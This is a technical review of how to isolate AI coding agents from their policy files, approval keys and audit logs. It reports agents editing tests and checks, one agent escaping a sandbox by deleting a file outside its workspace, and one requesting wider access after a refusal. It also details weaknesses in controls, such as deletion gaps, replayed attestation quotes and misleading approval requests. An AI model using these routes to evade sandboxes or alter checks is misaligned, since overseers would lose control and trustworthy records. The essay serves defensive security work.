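An agent that owns the folder containing the policy file can replace the file, even if root owns the file and nobody else can write to it. The agent can delete the file and create its own under the same name, and the controller will load the new file the next time it starts. If the agent can write to the parent folder, it can also rename the whole policy folder and create another in its place. An administrator therefore has to check every folder on the path, from the file to the top of the file system.

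The sticky bit partly protects files in shared temporary folders by letting only the owner of a file or of the folder delete or rename the file. It is simpler to keep the policy file out of any folder the agent can write to. The controller can also check the ownership and permissions of the policy and its folders at start-up and refuse to run if they are too loose. OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, makes a similar check by default before it accepts a user's list of login keys.

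The policy needs as much protection against changes as the signing key does. An intruder who changes the rule for deployments from "ask a person" to "allow" doesn't need to steal the key, because the controller will use it to approve the intruder's deployments. Unlike the key, the policy doesn't have to be secret, so the firm can let everyone read it.

The same applies to any file or folder that affects how the controller starts, including its service definition, its environment settings and the folders from which it loads program libraries. Anyone who can write to one of these can run their own code under the controller's account after the next restart, with access to the key. Hashing the key file or the main program would not reveal such a change.

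Jing hashed the policy gate's 1,635 lines of Python and its file of 17 rules before the tests, and kept the digests where the agent could not write, so that a later change to either would show. A policy file can also go missing or become unreadable, and a controller that treats a missing file as an empty list of restrictions would allow everything. Jing tested this fault along with others, such as an unwritable log, and the system refused to act in 87.5% of those tests.

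### Smaller views of the file system

File permissions are easy to get wrong, so it makes sense to add a barrier that does not depend on them. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own view of the file system. The program that launches the agent can leave the controller's folders out of that view and make the program folders read-only. If someone later sets the wrong permissions on the folder with the approval key, the agent still has no path to it.

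Landlock, a security module in the Linux kernel, lets any process restrict its own access rights, even without special privileges. These restrictions add to the existing access controls (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). They also bind all the process's future children, and each rule covers certain kinds of access to a folder and everything below it (*Landlock*, CS50's copy of the Linux manual page). A launcher can therefore limit itself to the workspace before it starts the harness. Every shell, test script and package installer that the agent later runs has the same limits and cannot lift them.

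The launcher must apply Landlock before any code that the agent can influence runs. It must also list every kind of access that Landlock should restrict. Writing to a file and deleting one are separate kinds, and Landlock does not restrict any kind that the launcher leaves out, so only the ordinary permissions apply to it.

File systems such as ext4 have an append-only attribute that can protect the log. Once an administrator sets it, programs can add to the end of the file but cannot overwrite, shorten, rename or delete it. A fault in the recorder could still produce false new entries, but it could not damage the old ones. Only a process with a particular administrator privilege can remove the attribute, so a separate privileged job, rather than the recorder, has to start a new log file under the old name. The attribute does not suit a log kept in a database, which has to rewrite parts of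 its file.

### Accounts, containers, virtual machines and hosts

Separate accounts share one kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can give the agent control of the whole machine. Stronger forms of separation share less:

| Separation | What it protects against | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The agent reading or changing the other components' files and memory | Administrator rights given to the agent, or a flaw in the kernel or a privileged program |
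| Container | Also the agent finding files and processes that the container leaves out | The same kernel flaws, a sensitive folder shared with the container, or access to the service that manages containers |
| Virtual machine | Also most flaws in the agent's own kernel, since the controller runs on a different one | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, a shared folder, or an administrator of the physical machine |
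| Separate host | Also complete control of the agent's physical machine | An administrator account or credential that works on both hosts, or a flaw in the controller's network service |

The most common failures in the right-hand column come from ordinary permissions rather than unknown flaws. Developers often let their own account run commands as root without a password, and an agent running under that account can do the same. On many systems, an account that can start containers can start one with access to the host's entire file system, which amounts to administrator access. If the coding agent needs to install system packages for its tests, giving it root inside a disposable virtual machine is safer than giving it either of these permissions on the controller's host.

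Kodathala and colleagues put ASU on a separate machine from the agent, which is the better choice for production. An agent that gains root on its own machine still has only a network connection to the controller. Separation no longer protects the controller if one administrator password opens both machines, or if an automation tool that can change both takes its instructions from the agent's workspace.

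### What a sandbox added to the policy gate

Few researchers have measured how much operating-system separation contributes compared with the policy check above it. Jing did so on Windows by comparing two versions of the same system. One relied on the policy gate and the check of file contents, while the other also ran the agent in a sandbox that let it write only inside its workspace.

The comparison used 117 dangerous operations in disguised forms, such as an unusual spelling of a path or a script that writes to a file directly. Of these, 36 (30.8%) got through without the sandbox and 9 (7.7%) got through with it. All 27 operations whose outcome changed were blocked only when the sandbox was on. The gate has to detect a dangerous request in whatever form it arrives, while the sandbox acts when the operation reaches the file system, where the spelling no longer matters.

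These figures come from a model of how the sandbox should behave. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the operations on the real system:

| Outcome | Operations |
|---|---|
| The sandbox or shell refused | 57 |
| A request for approval failed because nobody was there to answer | 4 |
| The agent itself declined | 5 |
| The operation could not run in the test set-up | 10 |
| It ran without any effect | 11 |
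| The result was unclear | 2 |
| It ran and had an effect | 5 |

Jing counted 66 of these as real tests of the sandbox: the refusals by the sandbox or shell, the failed approvals and the operations that had an effect. Five of the 66 succeeded, and this 7.6% rate is close to the modelled 7.7% only by coincidence. The model had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 operations, and none of the five operations it predicted would succeed was among the five that did.

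In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Jing ran the operations with the sandbox on and off and got 88 usable pairs. The sandbox changed 45 of them (51.1%) from executed to refused and none the other way. However, turning the sandbox off both gave the agent full access to the files and removed the need for approval, so some of the 45 refusals may be due to the approval rule rather than the limits on files.

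Of the five operations that had an effect, three deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write. The fourth result was unreliable because the agent had created its own scratch files. In the fifth, the agent escaped the sandbox by deleting a decoy file outside the workspace, and the system reported success. The sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. Jing's model included the assumption that a sandbox that refuses writes also refuses deletions.

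For the billing service, such a gap could let the agent delete the firm's log or policy file even though it could not edit either one. Anyone who sets up a sandbox should therefore test deletion separately, on every drive that holds important files.

The sandbox also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), while the policy gate alone refused none. The sample is too small for a precise rate (the 95% interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%). The original figure from the model was 11 refusals, but five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The six refusals occurred mainly because the gate's policy allowed writing to the workspace and to a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed it only in the folder where the session had started. A task could therefore pass the gate and then fail when it ran. Giving both layers the same list of folders would remove most of these refusals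 without weakening either layer.

An agent can also ask to leave the sandbox. In one unattended test, the agent requested wider access unprompted after a refusal. The system denied the request because nobody was available to approve it. Jing did not test what happens when a person is there to answer. The earlier findings about misleading approval requests suggest that a request such as "the build needs access to the system folder" might often succeed.

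### Testing the separation safely

Jing's tests show why an operator should test on a copy. When Jing first ran them without a sandbox, two operations reached the live installation through a network path that Windows provides for administrators, and deleted a protected file. Jing noticed because the test program checked a marker file after each case. Jing restored the file, excluded six operations that could still reach the live system, and ran the experiment again.

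Several early results also overstated the protection. Some operations never reached the agent. In other cases, the test program counted ordinary words in the agent's reply as a refusal, or a missing setting produced a "path not found" error that looked like protection. A fault in the policy code also made two types of request fail every time, which looked like stricter enforcement.

For the four-account layout, the operator can log in to the agent's account on a test copy and try these harmless actions:

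- Read a dummy key in the controller's folder.
- Replace and delete a dummy policy file, and rename its folder.
- Stop a test copy of the controller, and attach a debugger to it.
- Send the recorder a result through the executor's channel.
- Shorten the test log.

Each action should fail from the agent's account and succeed from an account that has the right to do it.

### Losing entries when several programs write

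Separation creates a practical problem for the log, because several programs now have something to record at the same moment. In Jing's ordinary tests, which ran one action at a time, every action had a complete set of entries. When Jing let several processes write to the log simultaneously, entries disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
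| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

Twelve other lines were torn, meaning only part of each entry was readable. No attacker was involved. The programs that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning, so nobody would have learned of the loss unless a separate check counted them.

To fix this, each process locks the file before writing, so the others have to wait. It then writes the whole entry in one operation and forces it to disk before releasing the lock. Jing repeated the test five times for each number of writers and lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

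With a single recorder that receives entries through a socket, only one process writes to the file, which avoids the collisions. This also suits a hash chain, because two uncoordinated writers could read the same latest digest and each add an entry that follows it. The auditor's check would then fail just as it does after tampering. The recorder still has to force each entry to disk before acknowledging it.

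Long logs can also make lookups slow. Jing's executor looks up each decision in the log before acting, and at first it searched the whole file. With 50,000 entries, finding a recent approval took about 164 milliseconds. Reading the file backwards from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill a log of this size in a month or two. An agent that kept asking about very old approvals could slow the controller down for everyone, so a busy system also needs an index.

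### Forged receipts and a shared system account

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a software factory, a pipeline that organises many agent runs into continuous delivery. Hua built it and runs it alone for six projects, mostly in health care and elderly care. Hua reports that agents in this pipeline had edited tests or other checks. In response, Hua protected those files and moved verification out of the agents' reach.

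A separate trusted host now runs the checks and, if they pass, signs a receipt with a key kept outside the agent's sandbox. Each receipt names the project, the task and the starting version of the code, and contains digests of the finished code and of the environment in which the checks ran. It is valid for at most an hour.

Hua tried to get false receipts accepted. The system rejected a receipt with altered contents, one signed with the wrong key and one that had expired. It also rejected receipts reused for a different task, starting version or environment, and a receipt for code that had changed after signing. It accepted the unaltered original. In a full run on a real machine, a change with a deliberate fault failed the checks, and the corrected version passed. Hua does not report how often each test was repeated, but one run is enough to confirm that a fixed rule exists.

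The receipts are therefore hard to forge from outside, but the machine that makes them is a weaker point. The same system user runs the checks and publishes the results on the same virtual machine, and the scheduler holds an administrator token. The checks also run code and tests that the agent has written. Unless something else confines them, these tests have the same rights as the program that publishes the verdict, and might be able to publish a verdict of their own.

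Hua does not describe how the system isolates these tests from the key and the publishing credentials, and lists this as an open question rather than an observed weakness. Hua acknowledges that the separation falls short of level 3 of SLSA, a standard for secure software builds. Level 3 requires signing keys to be kept away from user-defined build steps. No test had an agent try to reach the verifier, so the rejected forgeries show that the system recognises an invalid receipt, but not whether an agent could obtain a valid one for bad code.

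For the billing service, the firm should run the agent's tests under a separate account with no keys, preferably in a virtual machine that it discards after each run. A program under a different account can then read the result and sign it. The receipt should also name the policy version and the set of checks. Hua's list of fields contains neither, so a receipt issued before a policy change might still pass afterward, until the hour is over.

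### An administrator on the same machine

Every barrier described so far relies on the kernel, and root can change what the kernel enforces. For example, root can remove the append-only attribute from the log. Yama's strictest setting may stop root from attaching a debugger to the recorder, but root can restart the machine with Yama switched off.

*Right to History* distinguishes two levels of attacker. Level 1 attackers are agents without special privileges, and the paper claims its full guarantees hold against them. PunkGo does not defend against level 2 attackers, who have root on the host and can stop PunkGo, edit its stored entries and rebuild the Merkle tree to match.

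The paper calls PunkGo a kernel, but it is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system. Its guarantees hold at level 1 only if the operating system keeps the agent away from PunkGo's process and database. One of the paper's tests shows how the levels differ. The researcher bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five events directly in the database, and the inclusion proof for that event then failed. An attacker with root could also have rebuilt the tree, and the proof would then have succeeded.

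PunkGo also leaves it to the firm to supply the sandbox that stops the agent from acting without a submission. It checks and records what an agent submits, but the agent carries out the action itself and reports the exit code and the hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of these values but not whether they are true. In the four-account layout, PunkGo could serve as the recorder and part of the controller, but it could not replace the executor. It would be fast enough, since most actions took about 1.3 milliseconds and it handled around 400 per second.

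PunkGo does not log the actions it refuses. In a test with 20 submitted actions, it refused five and recorded only the other 15. Someone investigating build 215 might well want to know that the agent had tried to change a system file an hour earlier. PunkGo also checks permissions before deducting anything from the agent's usage budget, so a forbidden request appears to use none of the budget. This weakens the paper's argument that the budget discourages such probing.

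The budget applies to requests for a person's approval. Each refusal deducts 20% of the amount the action would have used. In the paper's example, the budget is 1,000 and each refusal deducts 3, so the agent could send more than 300 requests before the budget stopped it. To protect its engineer from too many requests, a firm would need a much smaller budget or a direct limit on how many the agent can send.

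Evidence that other parties keep, such as the customer's head digests and the hosting platform's deployment history, survives an attacker with root on the controller's machine. If the engineer signs approvals on her phone, as in ASU, the attacker cannot produce her signature either. But the attacker can change the screen that shows her what she is approving, so a signature made after the attack does not prove that she knew what she was approving.

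### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

*Right to History* proposes trusted hardware as the remedy for attackers at level 2 but leaves it for future work. One relevant kind is a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or TDX, which runs a program in memory that the rest of the system, including the operating system, cannot read. The recorder's key could stay secret there even if an attacker had root access outside. The recorder would accurately log whatever reached it, but the attacker could still stop it, withhold events or send it false ones.

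A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and keeps a record of the software that the machine has started. It stores this record in registers that software can extend but cannot set to a chosen value. To add a measurement, which is usually the hash of a program, the chip computes

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

A register's final value depends on every measurement and on their order, like the head digest of a hash chain. In a measured start-up, each program adds the hash of the next one before running it. If an administrator has replaced the kernel or the recorder, and the start-up process measures that program, the registers end up with different values.

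Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check these values. For the billing service it would work as follows:

1. The customer's auditor sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The chip signs a digest of its registers together with the nonce. The result is called a quote, and the signing key never leaves the chip.
3. An attestation service checks the signature with the chip's public key.
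4. It compares the registers with reference values for the software that the firm and the customer have agreed on.
5. It checks that the nonce in the quote is the one the auditor has just sent.

The auditor can then conclude that this machine started the agreed software, which no signature on a log entry can show. But the registers only record programs as they were at startup, so an attacker who later changes the recorder's memory leaves no trace there. The auditor also cannot detect a mistake in the agreed software from a quote.

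### A replayed quote that still passed

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) tested attestation on the record of an agent's action, using Project Veraison, an open-source attestation service that other developers use as a reference. Sokolov added the hash of an action's outcome to one of the TPM's registers, requested a quote and sent it to Veraison.

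| What Sokolov submitted | Veraison's verdict |
|---|---|
| A correct quote | Accepted |
| A quote made after measuring a different outcome | Rejected |
| A quote with one byte changed | Rejected |
| A correct quote from an earlier session | Accepted |

The last verdict is wrong. Veraison issues a new nonce for each session, and the TPM includes that nonce in the quote, but the Veraison component that verifies this type of quote never checked that the quote's nonce matched the session's. It checked only the signature and the registers, which are as valid in an old quote as in a new one.

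Suppose the firm's machine produces a correct quote on Monday, and on Wednesday an intruder with root replaces the recorder. When the auditor asks for a quote on Thursday, the intruder sends Monday's. Veraison accepts it, and the auditor believes the original recorder is still running. The mistake is easy to overlook because the quote looks fresh: Veraison's signed answer includes the nonce for Thursday's session, which Veraison copied from its own session data.

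Sokolov then read the source code for other types of hardware. A second TPM scheme also did not compare the nonces, although Sokolov did not run it. Three schemes for other platforms did compare them. Veraison leaves this step to each scheme.

The repair takes one line of code to make the quote's nonce available and a short policy rule to compare it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a later one. Sokolov reported the gap on 28 June 2026. A proposed change dated 10 July, which one of the project's maintainers approved, makes the nonce available and adds replay tests, but it does not include the policy rule. An operator who installs that change still has to add the comparison or confirm that another component makes it.

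The experiments used a TPM emulated in software, so they don't test how well a physical chip resists attack. The comparison would still be missing with a physical chip, because Veraison would treat a quote from real hardware in the same way. The emulation matters more for the successful results, because Sokolov filled the registers for the firmware, the start-up program and the kernel with fixed test values instead of measurements from a real start-up.

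Veraison could reject the different outcome because Sokolov had supplied the register value for the correct one in advance. This rejection shows less than it first appears to, because in practice the software on the machine decides which outcome to measure. An intruder with root could deploy build 215 but add the hash of "build 214 deployed" to the register, and the quote would match. To rule this out, the auditor has to know from the other registers that the agreed program is making the measurement, and has to trust that nobody has altered it since it started.

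Attestation moves some of the trust from the firm's administrator to other parties. Sokolov assumes that the chip is genuine, the attestation service is honest and the reference values are correct. If the billing firm runs the service and chooses the values, it can approve an altered recorder and receive a valid attestation for it. The customer is protected against the firm only if someone else runs the service or chooses the values. For example, an outside reviewer could examine the recorder's source code, build the program from it and publish the hash.
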